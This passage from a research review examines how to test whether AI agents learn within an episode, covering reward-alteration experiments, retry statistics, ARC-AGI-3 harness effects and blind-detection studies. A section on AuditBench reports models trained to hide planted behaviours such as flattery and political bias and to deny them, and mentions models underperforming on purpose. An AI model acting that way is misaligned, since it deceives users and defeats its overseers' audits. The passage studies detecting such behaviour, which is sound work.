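Damaged attempts worked as well as real ones. The researchers infer that the model relies on an attempt's surface form and relevance to the task, not on its meaning. They compare this with a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that language models do nearly as well when worked examples have random labels as when the labels are correct. They see learning from a record of rewards as another case of this ordinary in-context learning, not a form of reinforcement learning.

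The damage removed less meaning than this suggests. A program with one stray fragment still shows which method the model tried, and a shuffled list of commands still names the right objects. The experiment shows that the model needs neither a working attempt nor correctly ordered steps.

The ScienceWorld results also don't support the claim about relevance, since the model scored about the same with a record of attempts at another task as with a record of real attempts at the right one. The comparison doesn't include a model without a record, so it can't show whether any of these records helped.

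Two further results suggest that rewards can matter in this set-up. In ScienceWorld, when the researchers replaced the numbers with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the words lowered the score noticeably. In the programming tasks, records of the best earlier attempts worked better than records of the worst, but a program outside the model used the rewards to choose what the model would see. The researchers tested no models with more than 100 billion weights, so the largest models might behave differently.

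### Simple games in which false rewards did matter

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) had GPT-4o play three simple games with its weights frozen. It first played each game 100 times while its record of earlier games grew, and then played 100 test games. In a second condition, the researchers replaced the rewards in the record with random ones, and in a third they gave the model no record.

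| Average reward | True rewards | Random rewards | No earlier games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Taxi | −697 | −808 | −569 |

In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The model reached it in 66 percent of the test games with true rewards and never in the other two conditions. This success rate counts each game separately, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

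The blackjack result is weaker. The rules favour the dealer, so no strategy wins on average, and a score of 0.20 over 100 games must be partly due to luck. In Taxi, the model never completed the task and did best without earlier games.

Several differences could explain why false rewards mattered in Frozen Lake but hardly at all in the programming tasks. One is how much the model can work out by itself. A programming task describes what the program should do, so a model can judge an attempt by reading it. The Frozen Lake instructions give the position of the goal but not of the holes, so the model has to find them by playing. Kwon and colleagues make a related suggestion, that records of rewards help mainly when a model can already produce good attempts by itself.

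How the researchers randomised the rewards may also matter. In the programming experiment, they drew random rewards from values the model could plausibly have earned. In Frozen Lake, they drew either 0 or 1, the two possible rewards, with equal probability. About half of all steps therefore appeared to have reached the goal, including some that ended in a hole. Such a record misleads the model as well as depriving it of information.

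Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger did not test the model with the record but without rewards, so their results can't separate these two effects. Without rewards, the model could still have seen that a game ended on a certain square and, knowing where the goal was, inferred a hole there. If it had still learned the route, that would have shown that the random rewards did harm and the true ones weren't necessary.

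Copying may even explain the success in Frozen Lake. After early failures, the model found a route that worked and mostly repeated it. It averaged 6.4 steps per game, close to the minimum of six, so the ice can't have deflected it often and repeating the route was a good strategy. The rewards may have mattered mainly by showing the model which route to copy.

### Success within several attempts

Another common measure counts a task as solved if any of the first k attempts succeeds. As with the robot arm's cumulative success rate, even a fixed policy improves on this measure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

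success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RetroAgent* that their agent's success rate rose from 82.3 percent to 99.0 percent within three attempts, and describe this as rapid adaptation at test time. The tasks come from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. During training, the agent writes short lessons about its successes and failures and can look them up later. The researchers trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with an agent trained with GRPO alone.

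The first figure is the success rate on the first attempt, averaged over three runs, with help from lessons learned on the training tasks. Without these lessons, the agent's first-attempt rate was 77.1 percent, but it still reached 99.0 percent within three attempts, so the lessons can't explain the final figure.

If the agent had an 82.3 percent chance of solving each task, independent retries would raise its success rate to 96.9 percent within two attempts and 99.4 percent within three. The reported rise is smaller, but 99.4 percent is an upper limit because tasks usually differ in difficulty. If the agent always solved 82.3 percent of the tasks and never solved the rest, retries would add nothing.

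The figure for two attempts gives a tighter limit. A fixed policy tends to solve the easy tasks first, so the remaining ones are harder on average, and each new attempt should clear no larger a share of them than the one before. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the shares of tasks still unsolved after one, two and three attempts, then for any mixture of difficulties

f₃ ≥ f₂² ÷ f₁.

| Agent | First attempt | Within two | Within three | Limit for a fixed policy, given the first two figures |
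|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetroAgent | 82.3% | 93.0% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| RetroAgent without stored lessons | 77.1% | 91.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GRPO alone | 66.9% | 87.8% | 97.1% | 95.5% |

RetroAgent solved 60 percent of the remaining tasks on its second attempt and 86 percent of those still left on its third. Independent retries by a fixed policy shouldn't produce this rise. However, the result exceeds the most that such retries could produce by only about 2 percentage points, and success rates varied by up to 1.6 points between runs, so some of the excess may be chance. The agent trained by GRPO alone shows the same pattern without any stored lessons, so the cause may be something the agents share, such as how the test handles repeated attempts. The pattern therefore isn't good evidence for RetroAgent's own method.

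A retry baseline, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks three times with no record of its earlier attempts, would settle the question. The main results of Zhang and colleagues don't include one. The agent trained by GRPO alone can't serve as this baseline because it has a different policy and starts from a lower success rate.

The baseline has to use the same agent because some fixed policies gain more from retries than others. Suppose two agents with fixed policies each solve half of their tasks on the first attempt. One repeats the same moves on a given task, so it has still solved only half after three attempts. The other varies its moves and has an independent 50 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, so after three attempts it has solved 87.5 percent of tasks at least once.

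This matters for *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), whose repeated-attempt test Zhang's team followed. Its agent, LaMer, was trained over series of attempts. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, LaMer's success rate rose by 13.5 percent from one attempt to three, while the comparison methods gained less than 5 percent. The paper also reports that LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. That variety could produce a larger gain even if LaMer did not use its earlier attempts.

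### Separate attempts and matched controls

Plotting the success rate of each attempt separately avoids most of the retry problem. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* did this for mazes and a code-breaking game that its models hadn't trained on. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on series of three attempts succeeded more often with each attempt at both games. A model trained on single attempts soon stopped improving or got worse.

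| Success on the third attempt | Maze | Code-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Trained on series of attempts | 55% | 59% |

In the maze column, training on single attempts doubled the third-attempt score. The whole curve is necessary because the final figures alone can't show how much of either model's lead comes from general skill.

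*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* added a control without memory. A frozen model worked through related tasks, such as repairing faults in the same software project, with or without a record of its earlier work. Across four environments, the best way of keeping records raised the average success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 percent. Extra chances cannot explain this gain, because the researchers scored each task before the model could learn from its attempts at it, nor can easier later tasks, because the task order was the same in both conditions.

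The model with a record also looked up less information about its environment, which suggests it was reusing what it had learned. But it often skipped checks that the current task needed. Its record contained both observations and feedback on its success, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

A rising curve for a language-model agent therefore needs two comparisons beside it.

| Compared with retries without a record | Compared with altered rewards | What the curve supports |
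|---|---|---|
| No better | Not needed | No evidence of learning from the record |
| Better | About the same | The record helps, but not through its rewards |
| Better | Better | The agent's improvement depends on correct rewards |

The middle result doesn't show whether the agent learned from its observations or only benefited from rereading its own work. A tester could find out by altering the observations as well, for example by giving the agent a record from a maze with a different layout. The last result is convincing only if the agent also scores higher with correct rewards than with missing ones, since random rewards can lower scores. The tester also has to alter every part of the record that reveals the outcome. If the record still includes a message that the agent has reached the goal, changing the reward beside it may have no effect even on an agent that learns from success.

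## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games and the software around the model

When a language model plays a long game, software outside the model controls how much of the earlier play remains in its input. This software had an unusually large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's hidden games with one program managing its history and 99.9 percent with another.

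### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to build AI benchmarks, released the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

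Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. In the terms used here, a whole game is one episode. Repeated attempts at the same level are trials, but different levels are not, because each is a new puzzle. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a reset restarts only the current level and counts as an action.

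Anyone can play the 25 public games, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize keeps another 55 games for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition.

### What training can supply

A test of learning needs hidden games because a program with a fixed policy can get a perfect score on public ones. ARC Prize released such a program, which replays recorded human moves and scores 100 percent on all 25 public games. Hidden games have no recordings to replay, and luck rarely helps, since ARC Prize aimed for levels that random play solves at most once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play solves one of them once in 355 tries.

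A model can still use much of what it learned in training. The games assume a basic grasp of objects, geometry and physics, and once a player knows the rules, it needs only general planning skill to carry out a solution. Knowledge of other games can also mislead a model. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its moves on that theory.

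Developers could also train a model on large numbers of generated games that resemble the benchmark's. The model would still have to discover which rules apply, as the XLand agents did, but it would have less to learn. ARC Prize believes that similar training happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC-AGI's number code for colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the code. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 therefore share few mechanics with the public ones.

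A gap between public and hidden scores might reveal such training if the two sets were equally difficult. The paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder, so the gap is difficult to interpret.

Difficulty processing the grid can also be mistaken for a failure to learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 29 steps per level on these versions, compared with 47 for people, although it had scored only 0.40 percent on ARC Prize's hidden games. The text versions don't exactly reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles, so removing the grid may also have made the puzzles easier.

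ARC Prize argues that perception isn't the obstacle. With software that researchers had designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, up from 0 without it. The model could therefore play from the grid with help, but the software may have included the spatial reasoning that the model lacked. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the software.

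### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the agent's number of actions with that of a typical person who completed the level on first meeting the game. Reasoning between moves is free. For an agent that is no more efficient than the person,

level score = (person's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

game score = Σ (level number × level score) ÷ Σ level numbers.

An unfinished level scores 0, and an agent that uses fewer actions than the person gets a small, capped bonus. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the person, so a level completed right at that limit scores about 4 percent.

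Suppose a game has six levels and a typical person needs 20 actions for each. The table shows how many actions three invented agents use.

| Level | Weight | Steady agent | Improving agent | Agent that gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 36 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 22 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 25 | 20 | Not completed |
| Game score | | 64% | 64% | 64% |

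The steady agent scores (20 ÷ 25)², or 0.64, on every level. The improving agent scores 0.06 on the first level but 1 on the last, which has six times the weight. The third agent matches people for four levels and never finishes the sixth. A tester who sees only the total can't tell which of these agents improved as it played.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent

The best score at release depends on which scoring version is used. In March, when the baseline was the second-best of ten human players, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's April revision uses a more typical player as the baseline and puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 percent. Completing only the first level of a six-level game at human efficiency scores 1/21, or 4.8 percent, for that game, so an average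 of 0.50 percent is equivalent to doing that in about one game in ten.

Models with these low scores can still learn part of how a game works. ARC Prize later examined 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43 percent) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18 percent). The Decoder reports that in one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never realised that it had to line up the container first to reproduce a target picture. The V-MPO agent in Alchemy similarly failed to use helpful information it had uncovered.

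In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 percent for Opus 5, which also completed five public games that no model had beaten. Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. All these scores come from hidden games. However, the rise from July onwards may partly reflect how well each model handled the testing software.

### What the model could still see

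The software around the model, called a harness, sends each frame of the game to the model, passes the model's action back to the game, and assembles the history that the model reads before its next move.

After Sol's low score, OpenAI examined the official harness and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the private reasoning Sol wrote before each move, but kept its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit within that limit. A person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before a model finished it.

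OpenAI changed both settings so that the private reasoning was kept from one move to the next and compaction replaced the cut-off. In compaction, the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to all of a company's customers are acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings clearly.

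ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the hidden games, by how much reasoning the tester asked the model to do:

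| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also warns against the comparison many reports made between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

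### How far this is a memory comparison

Both conditions used the same Astra weights and hidden games, and differed mainly in the history available to the model. Astra scored at least 36 points higher at all six settings when the software preserved more of that history. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so individual figures may be off, but the gap is too large and consistent to blame on chance.

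It is harder to tell which kind of memory made the difference, because the adapter introduces compaction and retained reasoning together. Compaction can preserve observations that a cut-off would delete, such as what happened when the model first touched a red block. Retained reasoning preserves the model's interpretations of those observations, including half-finished plans. A model that loses only its plans can work them out again without learning anything new about the game. Separating the two effects would require two more conditions, one with retained reasoning alone and one with compaction alone.

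On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This odd result fits the idea that losing reasoning hurts performance. With no private reasoning, Astra may have written more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness keeps. Measuring the length of those replies would be a simple check.

Unfamiliar conditions may also have lowered the Standard score. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing it causes the same problem as wiping a recurrent network's memory mid-episode. OpenAI adds that models do slightly worse when their context is nearly full, which happens more often with a cut-off than with compaction.

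Astra also had memory in the Standard harness, where it kept detailed notes in its own shorthand, listing object positions, the effects of controls and the next steps of its plan. Comparing the harnesses therefore measures how much a better memory helps over a worse one. The full contribution of memory could be much larger, and a run in which the model sees only the current frame would help measure it.

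OpenAI attributes the official July scores partly to settings that its customers wouldn't normally use, and its *GPT-6 Astra* claims, based on the 99.9 percent score, that the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize thinks one harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed with the Standard harness, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Both positions are reasonable, but a test of adaptation measures the model together with its harness, so a low score with one harness can't establish that the model is unable to learn.

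The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, preserves history and also has models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against past moves and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35 percent with no change to its weights. The researchers reported this result themselves, on public games. They also reran games that had scored below 80 and kept the better score, which raises the average even if nothing carries over between runs.

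### Fewer actions, and where they come from

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt calls this a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The action count supports a weaker claim, because it combines the actions used to learn the rules with those used to apply them. Suppose a person explores for 10 actions and then carries out a solution in 30, while an agent explores for 15 and carries out its solution in 15. The agent uses fewer actions in total, although it took more actions to learn the rules.

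*DiG-bench* can separate the two by comparing runs in which the model receives the rules with runs in which it doesn't. If an agent needs 15 actions with the rules and 30 without them, discovering the rules takes about 15 actions.

Per-level action counts are more informative than a total, and others can compile them from the replays ARC Prize publishes. They differ from XLand's per-trial curves because the levels change, whereas the XLand game stays the same, and because the people who set the baseline were learning too. The steady agent in the earlier example needs a quarter more actions than people on every level, but if later levels depend on earlier discoveries, it may be learning just as they do. The baseline for a late level also leaves out everyone who didn't complete it, so it may come from better players than the baseline for the first level. In that case, an agent could improve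 from level to level without gaining on the baseline.

A memory-limited run would avoid this problem. After the agent finishes level 4, the tester runs level 5 from the start twice, once with the agent's full history and once with none. Starting at the beginning of a level means that the agent without a history hasn't lost its place in a half-finished plan. If the agent needs 60 actions without its history and 20 with it, the earlier levels saved it 40 actions. To check whether an empty history itself slows the agent, the tester can add a third run with the history of an unrelated game.

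## How reliably the tests detect adaptation nobody planned

ARC Prize built its games to find out whether models can learn. Nearly all the other testers were also looking for adaptation, because they had trained an agent to adapt, hoped it would, or wanted to check someone else's claim that it did. These results therefore show how well the tests detect an ability that testers expect, which is easier to find than one the developers never set out to produce.

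### The cases side by side

| Case | Main test | What it ruled out | What it left open | Did the developers expect adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, 2016–2018 | Return curves on new bandits, mazes and photographs | A fixed policy | Whether the networks plan, and how they cope with new kinds of task | Yes, they trained for it |
| Maze and blind navigation agents, 2016–2023 | Time to the goal on return visits; shortened and transplanted memory | For the blind agents, a layout stored in the weights | Whether the first agent would use its memory on a second trip | They looked for it, though nothing in the blind agents' training required a map |
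| OpenAI's robot hand, 2019 | Memory wipes, new physics, broken joints | Faster flips only because slow runs dropped out | How much of the memory concerned the physics and how much the cube's movement | They hoped for it and designed the training to encourage it |
| Networks on a risky two-armed machine, 2020 | Count of exploratory pulls | Learning in the networks that never tried the risky arm | Whether the same holds for much larger networks | They calculated when it should appear |
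| Alchemy, 2021 | Comparison with an ideal observer | The idea that half the top score meant half the learning | Why training on reward alone fell short | They built the game to reward it, but the original agents lacked it |
| XLand, 2021 | Recordings of single trials | Memorised solutions | Whether the agent remembered its failed attempts | No, they wanted success on the first attempt |
| XLand 2.0, 2023 | Score by number of trials | General skill as the cause of the rise | Kinds of rule absent from training | Yes, they trained for it |
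| Language models with altered rewards, 2026 | False or missing rewards; no record | For one model, correct rewards as the main cause of its improvement | Whether the model learned from observations or only reread its own work | Other researchers had claimed it |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Hidden games; two harnesses | Replayed solutions | How much the model learned from level to level | ARC Prize built the games to measure it |

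There is little evidence about unplanned adaptation. The XLand agents of 2021 are the closest to a documented case, but the evidence consists of a few recordings of behaviour that a fixed policy could also have produced. Botvinick's anecdote about a network that surprised its makers is another possible case, but his group designed its published experiments after it knew what it had found.

The table also can't show how often testers miss an ability, because an agent whose adaptation nobody noticed would not be in it.

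### Planting an ability for blind testers to find

To count how often a test misses adaptation, researchers need agents whose abilities someone already knows. One team could train some agents to adapt and others not to, then give them all to a second team without saying which are which. The second team's detection rate is the share of adaptive agents it identifies, and its false-alarm rate is the share of non-adaptive agents it wrongly labels adaptive. No known study does this for within-episode adaptation, but researchers have tried it with other abilities.

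In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) split into two teams to study object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. One team invented 30 agents with different strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tasks in a 3D arena. The other team saw only the results and used a statistical model to work out what each agent could do. That team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly.

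Two of the agents had no object permanence and went to wherever they had last seen the reward. The second team failed to spot them because this rule works whenever the reward stays where it disappeared. It fails in 36 of the 586 tasks that required object permanence, in which the reward rolls off in a new direction while the lights are out. A third agent did have object permanence, but only in tasks with one particular layout. The model did not include the type of task, so the agent's failures in other layouts counted as evidence that it lacked the ability.

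The model worked better for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on factors it included. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 for these agents and 0.28 for all 30. Testers looking for unplanned adaptation have a harder task because they may not know which factors bring it out.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool, in which another model writes many pieces of text for the tested model to continue.

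The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent for the hardest. In one planted behaviour, the model became much more peppy as a conversation went on. Some investigators had summaries that described this escalation but mistook it for a tendency to please the user. A tester who isn't thinking about learning could misread a rising score in the same way.

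The tests may detect unplanned abilities at lower rates than these. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberate training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a network, so a behaviour spread more widely may be harder to find. However, their investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. In one blind test they cite, three of the four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another, testers who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't identify the models that were underperforming on purpose.

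All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study can't show how often an investigator reports one in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests this with an ordinary Llama model that had no planted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, an AI auditor that read 50 of its answers correctly concluded that nothing had been planted only 8 percent of the time. With two other prompts, the auditor was right about half the time. Its usual mistake was to attribute a vague goal to the model, such as keeping users engaged. An open-ended search for unusual behaviour can therefore produce mostly false alarms.

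Researchers could run a blind test for adaptation with networks like the 400 that Lange and Sprekeler trained, some of which explored while others never did. One team would supply the networks, and a second team would choose the test machines and run the tests without knowing the networks' training history. To imitate unplanned adaptation, the first team could add networks that learn only under unusual conditions, such as very long episodes.

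### How each test goes wrong

| Test | Main route to a false alarm | Main route to a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | The agent succeeds through general skill and learns nothing. | The tasks are so unlike its training that an agent able to learn elsewhere fails. |
| Return curve | The score rises for another reason, such as repeated chances or the loss of hard cases. | The agent learns within the first trial, or the episode ends before its exploration pays off. |
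| Perturbation | A fixed policy recovers by reacting to something it can see. | A learner that trusts its old evidence doesn't recover before the test ends. |
| Memory ablation | The agent loses its place or meets unfamiliar inputs, so it does worse although it had learned nothing. | The agent still has the information elsewhere, for example in its notes or in how it has arranged nearby objects. |

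The false alarm in the last row can be large. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a frozen robot policy a memory for facts such as how many times it had repeated a movement. The robot succeeded in 67 percent of attempts, compared with 33 percent for an earlier policy without memory. When the researchers removed one kind of record, performance fell mainly in the tasks that needed it. A tester who saw only the drop could mistake this record of progress for learning.

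Two tests compensate for each other's errors when they fail for different reasons, and the most useful pair is a return curve and a memory ablation. The tester runs the same series of trials twice, once keeping the agent's memory and once wiping it between trials. If the score rises because of repeated chances, it rises equally in both runs. If the agent uses its memory only to track its place within a trial, wiping it between trials does no harm, because each trial starts from the beginning. A gain that appears only when memory is kept between trials is therefore good evidence of learning.

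*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a version of this pair. After a failed attempt, the system revises an agent's memory and lets it try again. A control agent gets the same number of attempts but keeps its original memory. Both share the same first attempt, so a lucky start can't favour either.

Held-out tasks and return curves also work well together, because the curve helps to separate general skill from learning, as it did in XLand 2.0. They still miss an agent that learns everything within the first trial, as a good Alchemy player does. The tester can detect such an agent by clearing its memory repeatedly during that trial, though the agent may then do worse because it has lost track of where it was in the trial.

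An agent that only reacts to what it sees can pass a perturbation test, so the test needs to be paired with a memory ablation. If a lamp marks the good arm, for example, such an agent recovers from a swap just as quickly with its memory erased. The test can also miss an agent that did learn within the episode but keeps relying on old evidence after the swap. A return curve recorded before the swap shows that earlier learning.

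Every combination of tests still makes some errors. If an episode is very short, the return curve and the perturbation test can both fail to detect learning. If none of the chosen tasks rewards learning, all four tests can miss an agent that would learn on other tasks.

### What a negative result rules out

Suppose a tester draws 30 tasks at random from those an agent will meet, and sees no adaptation in any of them. If a share p of all such tasks elicits adaptation, and the test never misses it, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. That probability falls to 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the tester can therefore say only that the share is below about 10 percent. For n tasks,

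upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 tasks, the bound is about 1 percent. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still adapt in 100 of them.

Missed cases weaken the bound. If the test detects adaptation in only 80 percent of the tasks where it occurs, the tester has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 12 percent for 30 tasks and 1.2 percent for 300. In a planting study, a test that finds all 20 planted learners may still have a detection rate of only 86 percent, because a test with that rate would find all 20 about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

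The bound fails when testers choose the tasks instead of sampling them at random. Suppose an agent adapts only in tasks that last more than an hour, which make up 10 percent of its work. A random sample of 300 tasks would contain about 30 of them. But a tester who chooses 300 short tasks because they cost less to run will see no adaptation, and the formula will give a bound of 1 percent when the true share is 10 percent.

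Related tasks cause a similar problem. A tester can learn a lot about XLand's generator from a thousand of its games, but as a sample of everything an agent might do, those games are closer to one task than to a thousand. Nobody has a list of all the tasks a general-purpose language model will receive. Records of past use are the nearest substitute, but they don't include the new tasks people will ask for.

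Choosing tasks can still be the better way to find an ability, if the tester picks those where learning would help the agent most. But failing to find adaptation on those tasks doesn't bound how often the agent adapts in its normal work.

The bound also applies to only one agent. In the experiment with a fixed record, Kwon and colleagues gave six language models the same 60 programming tasks. GPT-5-mini scored higher with the record and true rewards than without a record on 39 tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 10. Testing only Llama-3.1-8B would have given a poor idea of how often GPT-5-mini improves.

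A second calculation concerns how large an effect the tester can see in a single task. Scores vary by chance, so the tester needs repeated runs with and without memory. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² runs.

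The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

| Runs per group | Smallest effect the tester can expect to detect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 standard deviations |
| 63 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |

OpenAI's robot hand shows what this means in practice. Over ten attempts with the real hand, the best network's results had a standard deviation of about 15 moves around their average of 26.8. With ten ordinary attempts and ten with memory wipes, the researchers could have expected to detect only a difference of about 19 moves. With 10,000 simulated runs per group and the same spread, they could have detected a difference of 0.6 moves. (For very small groups, the formula is slightly optimistic because the tester also has to estimate the standard deviation.)

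Comparing success rates requires similarly large samples. When the success rate is near 50 percent, the outcome of a single episode has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so ten episodes per group can reveal only differences of about 60 points or more. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes roughly 390 episodes per group.

A tester can reduce the number of runs needed by matching them, for example by resuming the same saved simulation with and without the agent's memory. If the scores of matched runs have a correlation of 0.75, the tester needs a quarter as many runs as without matching, so 16 pairs can be enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation.

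A wide search also produces false alarms. Suppose a tester compares scores with and without memory in 300 tasks, 3 of which elicit adaptation. With 80 percent power, the tester should detect 2.4 of the 3 on average. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, chance alone will make memory look helpful in 2.5 percent of the other 297 tasks, or about 7, so most of the apparent discoveries will be false.

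Repeating the test on the tasks that passed takes few extra runs and leaves an average of about 1.9 real cases and 0.2 false ones. But a real case passes both rounds only 64 percent of the time, so if no task passes both, the bound for 300 tasks is about 1.6 percent rather than 1 percent. The bound applies only to effects at least as large as the one the tester used to choose the number of runs.

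### Behavioural tests or internal probes

Behavioural tests measure adaptation directly, since adaptation is a gain in performance and any harm would come from what the agent does. They also work on commercial models whose weights the tester can't inspect.

*AuditBench* gives some support for relying on behavioural tests. On the models that were easiest to investigate, tools that read or alter a network's internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 points. In one group of models, the investigator discovered a hidden dislike of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks internal activity into readable features, and in 15 of 16 with either of two purely behavioural tools. None of the hidden behaviours involved learning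 during an episode, so the tools may rank differently at detecting adaptation.

The main argument for looking inside an agent is that its behaviour reveals only what the chosen tests bring out. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. No test in such a maze can show whether it learned to seek doors or red things. A test with a blue door would, but only if the tester thinks to try one. Likewise, an agent may store information about its surroundings that no test has yet given it a reason to use.

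Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, compared scores and probes on small tasks where the correct hidden state is always known. In one task, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time, and the agent chooses the symbol on about half of the steps. It earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even. An agent that tracks whether the count is odd or even wins whenever it controls the last step and half the time when it doesn't, for a total of 75 percent. An agent that doesn't track this wins 50 percent of the time, which is two-thirds of the best possible score.

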